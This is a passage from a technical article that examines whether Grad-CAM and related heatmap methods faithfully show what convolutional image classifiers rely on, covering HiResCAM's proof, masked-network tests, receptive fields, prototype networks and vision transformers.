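XAI Tutorials' *Introduction to Grad-CAM* repeats the argument for the last layer and describes the result as revealing which parts of an image the model "looks at". *Capsule Neural Networks with Bayesian Optimization for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection* calls Grad-CAM the de facto standard for medical images and presents it as a way for clinicians to verify that a model focuses on meaningful anatomy. Grad-CAM can turn up problems. Selvaraju and colleagues used it to discover that a network trained to tell doctors from nurses was relying on faces and hairstyles.

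These are claims about the whole network, while Grad-CAM explains the head. Suppose the heatmap for the train photograph is red over the locomotive. The method has calculated that a weighted sum of 512 channels is large in certain cells of a 14 by 14 grid. To conclude that the network recognised the train by its locomotive, and to feel reassured by that, a reader has to accept four premises:

1. One weight per channel captures how the head uses it. This is true of the short head that CAM requires, but VGG's fully connected layers can treat the same channel differently at different positions.
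2. A cell stands for the patch of the image beneath it. The software takes this for granted when it stretches the grid over the photograph.
3. Knowing where the late features fire is enough to know what the network relies on. A red patch over the locomotive doesn't specify whether the network responded to the shape of the engine, its paint or a logo on its side. The viewer fills that in.
4. A map that lands on the object is a faithful map. People depend on this whenever they check a heatmap by eye. Of the 61 dental studies that Al-Hammad and colleagues reviewed, 56 checked in some way whether the explanation fell in a plausible place, and none tested whether it was faithful to the model.

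## Whether one weight per channel reflects how the score is computed

Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight and applies it to every cell. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every cell of every channel, so a wheel at the top left of the grid can raise the score while one at the bottom right has no effect. Grad-CAM replaces these separate weights with their average, which may not match the actual weight of any cell.

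### A feature map with four cells

Suppose the last convolutional layer has one feature map of 2 by 2 cells, and the head is a single fully connected layer with one weight per cell:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad w=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The head multiplies each cell by its weight and adds the products, which gives a score of $2\times3=6$, all from the top-left cell. The score would still be 6 if the bottom-right cell held 0 or 400 instead of 4.

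The gradient of the score with respect to a cell is that cell's weight, so the four gradients are 2, 0, 0 and 0. Grad-CAM averages them to 0.5 and multiplies the whole feature map by that number:

$$0.5\,A=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The brightest cell is the one at the bottom right, which the head ignores. HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

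$$\begin{pmatrix}2\times3&0\times1\\0\times0&0\times4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}6&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A better formula for the channel's weight would not help Grad-CAM here, because any positive weight gives a multiple of $A$, and all these multiples look the same after rescaling. For example, XGrad-CAM's weight would be 0.75. Its map would add up to 6, the correct score, but 3 of those 6 points would be in the bottom-right cell.

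Averaging can also get the sign wrong. If the bottom-right weight is −1 instead of 0, the score is $6-4=2$ and the average weight is 0.25. Grad-CAM still shows the bottom-right cell as the strongest evidence for the class, even though that cell is the only one that lowers the score. With weights of 2, −1, −1 and 0, the score is 5 but the average weight is zero, so the heatmap is blank.

### HiResCAM and its proof

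HiResCAM stands for high-resolution class activation mapping. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed it after tracing misleading Grad-CAM maps to the averaging step. Its map is

$$H^c_{ij}=\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}.$$

HiResCAM is gradient times input applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels. Its heatmap grid is no finer than Grad-CAM's. The "high resolution" in its name refers to the gradients, which it keeps separate at each position instead of averaging over each channel.

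Draelos and Carin proved that the map is exact when the head is one fully connected layer. Such a head computes

$$y^c=\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^c_{k,ij}\,A^k_{ij}+b^c,$$

where $w^c_{k,ij}$ is the weight for one cell of channel $k$ and $b^c$ is the bias. The gradient with respect to a cell is just $w^c_{k,ij}$. Substituting it into the formula for HiResCAM gives

$$H^c_{ij}=\sum_k w^c_{k,ij}\,A^k_{ij},\qquad \sum_{i,j}H^c_{ij}=y^c-b^c.$$

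Each cell of the map therefore equals that position's contribution to the score, positive or negative. Grad-CAM's map doesn't have this property on this head because Grad-CAM replaces every $w^c_{k,ij}$ in a channel with their average.

The proof covers less than the phrase "locations the model used" suggests. It applies to cells of the last convolutional layer, and Draelos and Carin assume without argument that these cells correspond to regions of the photograph. It also covers only net contributions, so if one channel adds 5 at some position and another subtracts 5, the map shows zero there even though the head used both. Like Grad-CAM, HiResCAM usually ends with a ReLU for display, which hides the evidence against the class.

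### Deeper heads

Draelos and Carin state that the guarantee doesn't extend to heads with several fully connected layers. They knew of no gradient-based method that gave clear maps for each class and had such a guarantee for every convolutional network. For applications where trust matters, they recommend CAM on the networks it was designed for, or HiResCAM on any network with one fully connected layer.

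The proof fails for deeper heads because a gradient there describes only small changes around the current activations. Take a two-layer head that reads a single cell $a$ and computes

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1).$$

When $a=3$, the score is $3-2=1$. Raising or lowering $a$ slightly leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is zero and HiResCAM assigns the cell zero attribution. But if $a$ were zero, the score would also be zero, so the cell is responsible for the entire score.

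The proof doesn't cover VGG, which has three fully connected layers. Part of the guarantee still holds for any head, because a cell with no connection to the score has a zero gradient and HiResCAM leaves it blank. However, a blank cell may still have affected the score.

Draelos and Carin (2021), in *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes*, extended the proof to their network AxialNet. It divides a chest scan into horizontal slices, applies the same convolutional layers and the same fully connected layer to each slice, and averages the slice scores. Averaging over $H$ slices only divides every weight by $H$. Everything after the last convolutional layer is therefore still one weighted sum, and HiResCAM is still exact up to a constant.

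### Networks where the fault disappears

Many common networks don't have this problem at the last layer. ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet use global average pooling followed by one linear layer, the design that CAM requires. The gradient is then the same in every cell of a channel, so HiResCAM gives the same heatmap as CAM and Grad-CAM.

The four-cell example shows what Grad-CAM does on other heads. Suppose the head averages the feature map and multiplies the result by 2. The average of 3, 1, 0 and 4 is 2, so the score is 4. The gradient is 0.5 in every cell, and both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give

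$$\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The same map that was wrong before is now correct, and its cells add up to the score of 4. Grad-CAM in effect explains every network as if its head pooled, whether or not it does.

Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026), in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, observed this agreement in practice. They converted malicious programs into images and classified them with MobileNetV2, a lightweight convolutional network. On heatmaps scaled from 0 to 1, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differed by $4\times10^{-8}$ on average and by $3\times10^{-7}$ at most, about the size of rounding error.

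Global average pooling at the start of the network's head explains the agreement better than the small size of the last feature maps, which is Bhavikatti and Stamp's explanation. Their maps are 7 by 7 cells, but the methods disagree in the four-cell example, where the maps are even smaller. The layers after the pooling receive only each channel's average, so they can't treat one position differently from another. This holds even though the head has a hidden layer after the pooling and so doesn't meet CAM's requirements. The two methods agree on such a network, but the proof doesn't cover it, and both could give a channel the wrong weight.

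The agreement also applies only to the last convolutional layer. At an earlier layer of a ResNet, there are more convolutions and ReLUs between the layer and the score, so the gradients can differ from cell to cell, and averaging them loses information again.

### Tests on photographs

To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin needed networks without global average pooling. They took the convolutional layers of a ResNet and a DenseNet, added one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer to each, and trained the resulting networks on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 classes of object and an outline of each object. They used 1,449 photographs for testing.

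They first measured how far each heatmap was from the cells' true contributions, using the L2 distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences). Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes on the ResNet version, and from 0.70 for potted plants to 2.80 for aeroplanes on the DenseNet version. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class.

HiResCAM's distances are guaranteed to be zero, because the proof shows that its map equals the true contributions, so the test compares the map with itself. Grad-CAM's distances show that the two methods disagree on trained networks as well as in constructed examples. The size of the disagreement is harder to judge, because the paper gives no distance for a random or uniform map to compare with figures such as 1.56 for trains.

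In the second test, Draelos and Carin showed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for the same photograph and class side by side, in random order and without naming the methods. Workers said which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the labelled object. Five workers answered each of the three questions for each of 250 pairs, giving 3,750 judgements.

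Workers called the Grad-CAM highlight smoother or rounder more often than the HiResCAM one in all 20 classes, bigger in 16, and more focused on the object in 18. For trains, workers rated Grad-CAM as more focused in 62 per cent of answers and HiResCAM in 16 per cent, and saw no difference in the rest. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with the true outlines, at 31.8 per cent against 29.1 for HiResCAM on the ResNet version and 29.4 against 28.9 on the DenseNet version.

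Someone choosing between the methods by eye would therefore tend to choose the one that departs from the network's calculation. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM enlarges the highlight by overemphasizing a few channels. When a channel has a large average gradient, Grad-CAM displays all of its active cells, including those that had little weight in the head. If the channel responds to the whole object, the highlight covers more of the object.

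Potted plants were an exception. Workers called the HiResCAM highlight bigger in 68 per cent of answers and the Grad-CAM one bigger in 22 per cent. In one example, Grad-CAM highlighted only the plant, while HiResCAM showed that other parts of the photograph had also raised the score. A user checking the Grad-CAM map for reliance on the background would have wrongly concluded that there was none.

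### Chest scans

AxialNet is a case where the difference could matter to a doctor. Draelos and Carin trained it on a collection of 36,316 chest CT scans to detect 80 abnormalities. They used the same network to make Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for the same scan and abnormality.

For great vessel atherosclerosis, interstitial lung disease and honeycombing, the paper's examples look reasonable with either method. For groundglass, opacity and aspiration, which are lung findings, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart or the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. The proof covers AxialNet, so in these cases Grad-CAM misrepresented which cells had raised the score.

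Draelos and Carin hypothesize that these lung abnormalities look light grey on a scan and activate channels that respond to light grey. The heart is a stronger light grey than the lung tissue around it, so those channels respond even more to the heart. In the four-cell example, the lung corresponds to the 3, which the head uses, and the heart corresponds to the 4, which the head does not use. They did not test this explanation separately.

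They also scored how much of the highlight fell in organs where the abnormality can occur, with 100 meaning all of it. Their first network, trained only on whole-scan labels, scored 20.1 with Grad-CAM and 20.7 with HiResCAM. The network sometimes relied on the wrong places. In an overweight patient, for example, the HiResCAM map for atherosclerosis highlighted fat in the body wall instead of the blood vessel.

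A second network received a training penalty whenever its HiResCAM map showed positive evidence outside the permitted organs. HiResCAM's score rose to 27.6, while Grad-CAM's rose only to 21.4. The 27.6 is weak evidence for HiResCAM as a method, since the training aimed to improve HiResCAM's map. Grad-CAM's small change is more informative, because the training had moved much of the network's evidence into the right organs and someone monitoring it with Grad-CAM would have seen little of that improvement.

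The gap between the methods varied considerably across networks. On a smaller set of scans, one older design scored 0.0 with Grad-CAM and 14.6 with HiResCAM. A version of AxialNet that started from random weights scored slightly higher with Grad-CAM (15.1) than with HiResCAM (14.1). A network built to CAM's requirements scored 15.7 with both, as expected from the mathematics.

### A theorem about an untrained network

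Taimeskhanov and colleagues built networks in which part of the image can't affect the score, then checked whether heatmaps highlighted that part.

They began with a network simple enough to analyse mathematically, with one convolutional layer of $V$ filters, a ReLU, max-pooling and a single linear layer. They fixed the linear layer's weights at zero for the lower half of the grid, so the lower half of the image can't affect the output, apart from a small overlap at the boundary. They drew the filters and the remaining weights independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, as they might be before training.

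The theorem gives a lower bound on the expected Grad-CAM value at any cell when $V$ is greater than 20:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{ij}\right]\ \ge\ \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m_{ij}\rVert_2.$$

Here $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the feature maps, $h'$ and $w'$ are their values after pooling, and $m_{ij}$ is the patch of the image under the filter. The last factor, the norm of the patch, is zero only if the patch is completely black, so the expected value is positive everywhere else, including in the half of the image that the head ignores.

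The proof has three main steps:

1. A channel's Grad-CAM weight is the sum of its remaining head weights divided by the number of cells. These weights are random with mean zero, so the channel's weight is too.
2. Multiplying the feature maps by these weights and adding them up gives a number at each cell that is equally likely to be positive or negative, provided some filter responds there. Its typical size depends on how strongly the filters respond.
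3. The final ReLU removes the negative values, so the average is positive.

The expected value is therefore positive only because of the ReLU. Without it, the average would be zero everywhere. More importantly, the calculation is the same for both halves of the image, whether or not the head is connected to the cell. Two patches with the same pattern and brightness therefore get the same expected highlight, even if only one of them can affect the score.

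The requirement of more than 20 filters comes from an inequality used to simplify the result. With fewer filters, the expectation is still positive, but the bound is no longer useful.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes a network at initialisation and with only one linear layer. They defend the single layer because this design has been dominant since ResNet. However, the theorem applies to heads that keep the positions separate, and ResNet averages each feature map before its linear layer, so it has no separate weights for the lower half to set to zero.

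### A trained network with part of the image cut off

The same authors then trained a modified sixteen-layer VGG on ImageNet. Its last convolutional layer produces 256 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, with no pooling afterwards. They permanently set the first fully connected layer's weights for the bottom nine rows to zero, so the head uses only the top five.

Cells in the top five rows also respond to pixels well below their own position, so this cuts off less than nine fourteenths of the photograph. Tracing the connections back through all the layers shows that only the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24 per cent of the image, have no effect on the score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this strip the dead zone.

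With the mask, the network's first guess was right on 66.5 per cent of validation photographs, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same network without it. The correct class was among its first five guesses on 87.0 per cent, compared with 90.4 per cent. They suggest the drop was small because objects in ImageNet photographs are usually near the centre.

They made two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the dead zone. STACK-MIX joins the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another. The join is obvious, so they also made the more natural-looking STACK-GEN by prompting an image generator for one animal stacked on top of another. Using the same class twice makes the test demanding, because a channel that responds to the upper animal's face will probably respond to the lower one's too, and a single weight highlights both.

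Their measure compares the heatmap's values in the dead zone with its values overall. Let $\Lambda$ be the heatmap after resizing to 224 by 224, and $\Lambda_{\text{dead}}$ its bottom 54 rows. The score is

$$100\times\frac{\lVert\Lambda_{\text{dead}}\rVert_2}{\lVert\Lambda\rVert_2},$$

where each norm is the square root of the sum of squared values. A map with nothing in the dead zone scores 0. The score isn't a percentage of the highlighted area, however. A uniform map, with the same value everywhere, would score $100\times\sqrt{54/224}$, or about 49, although only 24 per cent of it lies in the dead zone.

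The table gives the mean and standard deviation for each method, in order of STACK-MIX score. Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights that maximise the class score when the heatmap masks the photograph.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
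| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |

Every method that gives each channel one weight highlighted the dead zone to some extent. Grad-CAM scored 22.7, well below a uniform map, so most of its highlight was in the visible part. Measured in squared values, about 5 per cent of its map was in the dead zone. Eigen-CAM scored slightly worse than a uniform map would, which is unsurprising because it doesn't use the class score.

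Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM base their weights on measured changes in the score. Nothing in the dead zone can change the score, so the weights reflect only what the network can use. Their results were still about 20 because both methods apply each weight to the whole feature map, including the dead zone. Grad-CAM does this too, and the dead zone doesn't affect its relative weights either. In each channel, 126 of the 196 gradients are zero, but including them in the average shrinks every channel's weight by the same proportion, which rescaling cancels.

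HiResCAM scored zero because the gradient is zero in all nine masked rows, so its formula would give the same result for any photograph. This doesn't show that HiResCAM is right about the cells it highlights, since the proof doesn't apply to this network, which has several fully connected layers. HiResCAM also left much more of the photograph blank than the dead zone, including areas that could affect the score.

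The masked network is an extreme case, since ordinary training doesn't set nine rows of weights to exactly zero. The scores in the table therefore don't show how far off Grad-CAM would be on a standard VGG. The chest scans are better evidence that the fault occurs in practice, because the fully connected layer in that network learned its own weights and Grad-CAM still highlighted the heart for findings in the lungs.

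## Whether a cell of the last layer stands for the image patch beneath it

On the masked VGG, HiResCAM left blank a large part of the photograph that could affect the class score. This error comes from stretching the grid over the photograph, not from the channel weights. The stretched map doesn't show that cells also respond to pixels well outside their own blocks.

### How much of the photograph a cell can read

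A cell's receptive field is the region of the photograph that can influence it. Its width depends only on the network's design. Let $r_l$ be the width in pixels of the region that one cell of layer $l$ can read, and let $d_l$ be the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells. A pixel reads only itself, so both numbers start at 1. A layer whose filter is $k_l$ cells wide and moves $s_l$ cells at a time gives

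$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l-1)\,d_{l-1}, \qquad d_l = s_l\,d_{l-1}.$$

VGG's convolutional filters are 3 cells wide and move one cell at a time, so each layer adds $2d_{l-1}$ pixels to the width and leaves the distance unchanged. Its pooling layers take blocks 2 cells wide and move two cells at a time, so each adds $d_{l-1}$ pixels and doubles the distance. For the sixteen-layer version, this gives:

| After | Distance between cells (pixels) | Width of receptive field (pixels) |
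|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers 1–2 | 1 | 5 |
| First pooling | 2 | 6 |
| Convolutional layers 3–4 | 2 | 14 |
| Second pooling | 4 | 16 |
| Convolutional layers 5–7 | 4 | 40 |
| Third pooling | 8 | 44 |
| Convolutional layers 8–10 | 8 | 92 |
| Fourth pooling | 16 | 100 |
| Convolutional layers 11–13 | 16 | 196 |

All the filters are the same width, but each of the first two layers widens the image window that a cell depends on by only 2 pixels, while each of the last three widens it by 32. Cells in the last convolutional layer are 16 pixels apart, and each depends on a window of 196 by 196 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph.

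Only the four cells in the middle of the grid have windows that fit entirely inside the photograph, and each of those windows covers 77 per cent of it. A corner cell's window extends past the edges, where the network fills in zeros, so it covers only 106 by 106 pixels of the photograph, or 22 per cent. By comparison, the heatmap assigns each cell a block of 16 by 16 pixels, which is 0.5 per cent of the photograph. A pixel near the middle can influence at least 144 of the 196 cells.

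*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that computes the exact image window for every cell in any network. In VGG-16, the average window covers 52.5 per cent of the image after the fifth pooling layer and about 47 per cent at the last convolutional layer, just before that pooling.

### What upsampling assumes

Upsampling, the resizing step, puts each cell's value at the centre of its 16 by 16 pixel block and fills in the values between them. This turns 196 values into 50,176, and Carmichael and colleagues warn that the smooth result can lead non-experts to think the method estimated a value for every pixel.

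The calculation uses only the sizes of the two grids, so it would give the same result whether each cell depends on 16 pixels or on the whole photograph. It also assumes that the cells are in the same order as the pixels. Carmichael and colleagues point out that swapping the rows and columns of the last layer would break this correspondence. If the head's weights were rearranged to match, every class score would stay the same, but the heatmap would be flipped across its diagonal.

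Convolutional networks do not normally swap rows and columns, so the cells of the last layer are usually in the same order as the image patches beneath them. The bigger problem in practice is that a cell's receptive field can be wider than its patch.

### The masked VGG again

The masked VGG has the same layers up to the last convolution, so the same windows apply. Its head uses only the top five rows of cells. The blocks beneath those cells cover pixel rows 1 to 80, but the fifth row's windows reach down to pixel row 170, just above the dead zone.

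HiResCAM assigns zero to every cell from the sixth row down. Interpolation fades the fifth row's values to zero halfway through the next block, so the heatmap is blank from pixel row 89 to the bottom. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that this blank area covers 61 per cent of the photograph, compared with 24 per cent for the dead zone. The 82 blank rows above the dead zone, 37 per cent of the photograph, can still affect the score.

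The bottom quarter and the strip above it are both blank, so a user would naturally assume that the network ignored both, but it used the strip. HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't rule out such errors, because it covers cells, not pixels.

Spreading each cell's value over its whole window would fix the boundary, so that the map reached row 170 and left exactly the dead zone blank. But the map would be extremely blurred, since most windows cover a large part of the photograph, and it would give pixels at the edge of a window the same weight as those in the middle.

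### Most of the influence comes from near the centre

Pixels in the middle of a window usually matter more because they have more routes to the cell. Take three convolutional layers along a single line, each with filters 3 cells wide. One cell at the top can read seven cells at the bottom, and the numbers of routes from them are

$$1,\;3,\;6,\;7,\;6,\;3,\;1.$$

The middle cell has seven of the 27 routes, and each end cell has one. On a two-dimensional grid, the horizontal and vertical counts multiply, so the middle cell has 49 routes and a corner cell has one.

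Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, analysed how this pattern develops in deeper networks. They measured a pixel's influence by the gradient of a cell with respect to it, and used the term "effective receptive field" for the region where this influence isn't negligible. (The term can be confusing, because *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses it for the whole region that can possibly influence a cell.)

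If all the filter weights are equal and there are no ReLUs, the influence approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve, as layers are added. With $n$ layers of filters $k$ cells wide, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

The effective field therefore grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full window grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the effective field fills a smaller fraction of the window as the network gets deeper. Luo and colleagues found the same shape with random weights, and nearly the same shape with ReLUs.

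They also measured the effective field in trained networks. In a residual network that labels each part of a street scene, and whose top-layer cells are 16 pixels apart as in VGG, the theoretical window was 505 by 505 pixels. The effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after. In a second network, trained on images of 32 by 32 pixels, the theoretical window was 74 by 74, but the effective field did not fill the image even after training.

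A cell over the locomotive can in principle respond to almost any part of the photograph, but it probably depends mostly on pixels around the locomotive. This is the best defence of last-layer heatmaps. It would also explain why Grad-CAM located objects as often as it did in the ImageNet test, which would be hard if cells depended little on the pixels beneath them.

However, the effective field is much larger than a cell's block. In the street-scene network, a field 150 pixels across is more than nine blocks wide. For VGG, adding up the spread from each layer, with equal weights and pooling treated as averaging, gives a standard deviation of about 26 pixels. Under these assumptions, only about 6 per cent of the influence on a cell comes from the 16 by 16 pixel block beneath it. Trained weights would change these figures, but probably not enough to confine the influence to one block.

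By the same estimate, roughly a quarter of the influence on the fifth row of cells in the masked VGG would come from below pixel row 88, where HiResCAM's heatmap is wrongly blank. Very little would come from near row 170. The top of the blank strip therefore probably affects the score much more than the bottom does.

This defence is also limited because the Gaussian describes an average over many inputs, while a heatmap explains one photograph. Luo and colleagues note that the influence in a real network depends on the photograph. A ReLU that outputs zero blocks every route through it, so for a particular photograph the open routes may lead mainly to one side of the window. The heatmap can then be wrong even when the average is well centred.

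### Prototype networks

Prototype networks provide a more direct test of upsampling. They classify a photograph by comparing its parts with stored examples, called prototypes. ProtoPNet, the network that *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced, does this in five steps:

1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of cells, as in any other convolutional network. Each cell holds a list of numbers, one per channel.
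2. Each prototype is a list of the same length, taken from one cell of a training photograph. The network measures how similar it is to every cell in the new photograph, which gives one similarity map per prototype.
3. The network keeps only the highest value in each map.
4. A linear layer combines these values into class scores.
5. For display, software upsamples the similarity map and draws a box around the highest 5 per cent of its values. The user sees this patch next to the matching patch from the training photograph.

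The last step is the same kind of stretching that Grad-CAM uses. It is easier to test here because each prototype's contribution depends on a single known cell, with no averaging of gradients. If the box is in the wrong place, the fault lies in the step from cell to pixels.

*This Looks Like That* reports that the patches closest to a prototype generally show the same thing. One prototype's closest patches were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and another's were yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. This is some evidence for upsampling, because patches from unrelated places would not all show heads. But it doesn't show that the network used only the head. A cell that responded to the whole bird could produce the same patches if it happened to lie over the head.

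Carmichael and colleagues found that most of the front ends in earlier prototype networks have receptive fields that cover, on average, 100 per cent of the image. The smallest average was about 70 per cent, for VGG-19, while the box drawn to mark the patch covers only about 5 per cent.

### Tests of where the match comes from

Carmichael and colleagues compared upsampling with their own method, which spreads each similarity value over the cell's receptive field and keeps the highest value where fields overlap. They started with an image of random pixels and restored the original pixels one at a time, beginning with those that had the highest heatmap values. With a better map, the prototype's similarity should return to its original value sooner.

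The table gives the share of pixels they had to restore. The front ends are ordinary networks cut off at different depths.

| Front end | Average receptive field (% of photograph) | Restored with upsampling (%) | Restored with receptive fields (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 to fourth pooling | 15.7 | 35.5 | 7.0 |
| VGG-19 to fourth pooling | 22.8 | 99.9 | 21.4 |
| VGG-16 to fifth pooling | 52.5 | 55.5 | 32.0 |
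| VGG-19 to fifth pooling | 70.4 | 92.9 | 43.4 |
| ResNet-50 to third stage | 69.8 | 97.8 | 72.8 |

Upsampling did worse in every case. The figures overstate the problem, though, because a map scores badly if it ranks even a few necessary pixels last. The paper also reports the area under the recovery curve, where a score near 1 means almost immediate recovery. For VGG-16 up to the fifth pooling layer, upsampling scored 0.82 and the receptive-field method 0.90. For ResNet-50, the scores were 0.42 and 0.58. This suggests that upsampling found many of the relevant pixels early but missed others.

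In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested whether the displayed patches contain the pixels that matter. They studied ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a related network that uses prototypes to choose a path through a decision tree. As an alternative to upsampling, they used a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that starts at the matching cell instead of the class score.

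They blackened up to 2 per cent of each photograph, starting with the pixels each method rated highest, and measured how much of the similarity remained. For ProtoTree on bird photographs, an average of 95 per cent remained with upsampling, 98 per cent with randomly chosen pixels and 65 per cent with relevance propagation. Upsampling was therefore barely better than chance at finding the most important pixels.

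The difference was smaller for ProtoPNet with the same type of front end, a ResNet-50: 71 per cent of the similarity remained with upsampling, 61 per cent with relevance propagation and 93 per cent with random pixels. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest this is because they cropped ProtoPNet's photographs to the bird, which makes the bird harder to miss.

They then used hand-drawn outlines to count patches that were almost entirely background, with less than 5 per cent of the patch overlapping the bird. For ProtoTree, upsampling put 51.9 per cent of the patches in test photographs on the background, compared with 0.5 per cent for relevance propagation. In one example, the upsampled patches suggested that the network was comparing only tree branches, when it was also using the bird.

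The outlines measure only localisation, but the blackening test supports relevance propagation for the same network. The exact size of the error is less certain. SmoothGrad, which averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the photograph, put 14.5 per cent of the patches on the background.

In this case, upsampling made a network look more dependent on the background than it was. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), a longer version of the study, cites earlier work in which imprecise ProtoPNet patches had the opposite effect, hiding a network's reliance on an artefact such as a watermark.

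### Changing the pixels outside the box

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) found the prototype with the strongest match for each test photograph and drew a box around the highest 10 per cent of the upsampled map. They then searched for small changes to the pixels outside the box that would weaken the match. If the match depended only on what was in the box, no such changes would exist.

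For ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 front end, the changes reduced the match by 23.7 per cent on average, often moved the box, and lowered accuracy on the bird photographs from 76.4 to 68.2 per cent. With VGG-16, the match fell by only 7.0 per cent, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to the network's narrower receptive field.

These are worst-case results, because the changes came from an optimisation procedure designed to weaken the match. Ordinary differences in background might have much less effect. The test shows that pixels outside the box can affect the match, but it doesn't measure how much they contributed to the original match.

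The result depends on more than the size of the receptive field. TesNet, another prototype network with a ResNet-34 front end, lost only 3.4 per cent of its match. It measures similarity differently, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but Sacha and colleagues think the similarity measure is the main reason for TesNet's robustness.

Training also affects how sensitive the network is to distant pixels. Covering random rectangles of the training photographs with grey or noise reduced ProtoPNet's loss of similarity from 23.7 to 5.0 per cent and slightly raised its accuracy on unaltered photographs, from 76.4 to 78.6 per cent. The theoretical receptive field was the same in both cases, so much of the sensitivity to distant pixels was learned and was unnecessary for accuracy.

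Another well-known criticism of prototype networks is that they can match two patches that don't look alike to a person, even if the box is in the right place. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed this by adding noise too faint for people to see, which made a ProtoPNet match a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's stomach. They placed the noise in the patches whose similarity they wanted to change, so the experiment doesn't test whether distant pixels matter. They also accept that convolutional layers preserve spatial relations well enough for upsampling.

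### Smaller windows

One solution is to build networks whose cells each depend on only a small part of the photograph. *This actually looks like that* (2024) attributes ProtoPNet's coarse maps to its large receptive fields and replaces its front end with a BagNet, a network designed to have small receptive fields. Carmichael and colleagues instead cut ordinary networks off at an earlier layer. Both approaches change the network, so they don't help someone who needs to explain an existing one.

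Shrinking the receptive field can lower accuracy only modestly. In Carmichael and colleagues' tests on bird photographs, a thirteen-layer VGG cut off at the fourth pooling had an average receptive field of 9.7 per cent of the image and an accuracy of 75.3 per cent. A nineteen-layer VGG kept up to the fifth pooling had an average receptive field of 70.4 per cent and an accuracy of 80.1 per cent. They describe their networks as the only ones of this type that truly locate object parts, which is hard to accept when a cell's receptive field covers most of the photograph.

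For existing prototype networks, the alternative is to trace the match back to the pixels. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) does this with relevance propagation, because simple upscaling relies on the front end preserving spatial information.

These findings apply only in part to Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM and prototype methods both stretch a last-layer grid over the photograph, so both can misplace evidence. But a prototype match depends on one cell, while a Grad-CAM map usually combines many cells over a large object. An error of a few blocks may therefore not change which object the map highlights. The risk is greater when two objects are close together, when the object is small, or when the user wants to know which part of it mattered. If a Grad-CAM map is red over a locomotive's wheels, the network may well have used the rails just below them.

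### Vision transformers

In a vision transformer, the receptive field covers the whole photograph from the first layer. A typical transformer cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 and turns each patch into a token, which is a list of numbers. Attention then lets every token take in information from every other. Leaving out some details, one such step is

$$t_i' = t_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\,V t_j,$$

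where $t_i$ is the token for patch $i$, $V$ is a matrix of learned weights, and the attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive numbers that add up to 1 over $j$. The weight between two patches can be large even if they are at opposite corners of the photograph.

The argument about routes doesn't apply to transformers. In a convolutional network, nearby pixels have more routes to a cell because information can move only a short distance in each layer. Every patch in a transformer can reach every token in one step, so any extra influence from nearby patches has to come from training. The only built-in advantage belongs to the token's own patch, because the first term, $t_i$, carries the token's previous content forward. This lets the token keep information about that patch, but information from elsewhere can still build up alongside it.

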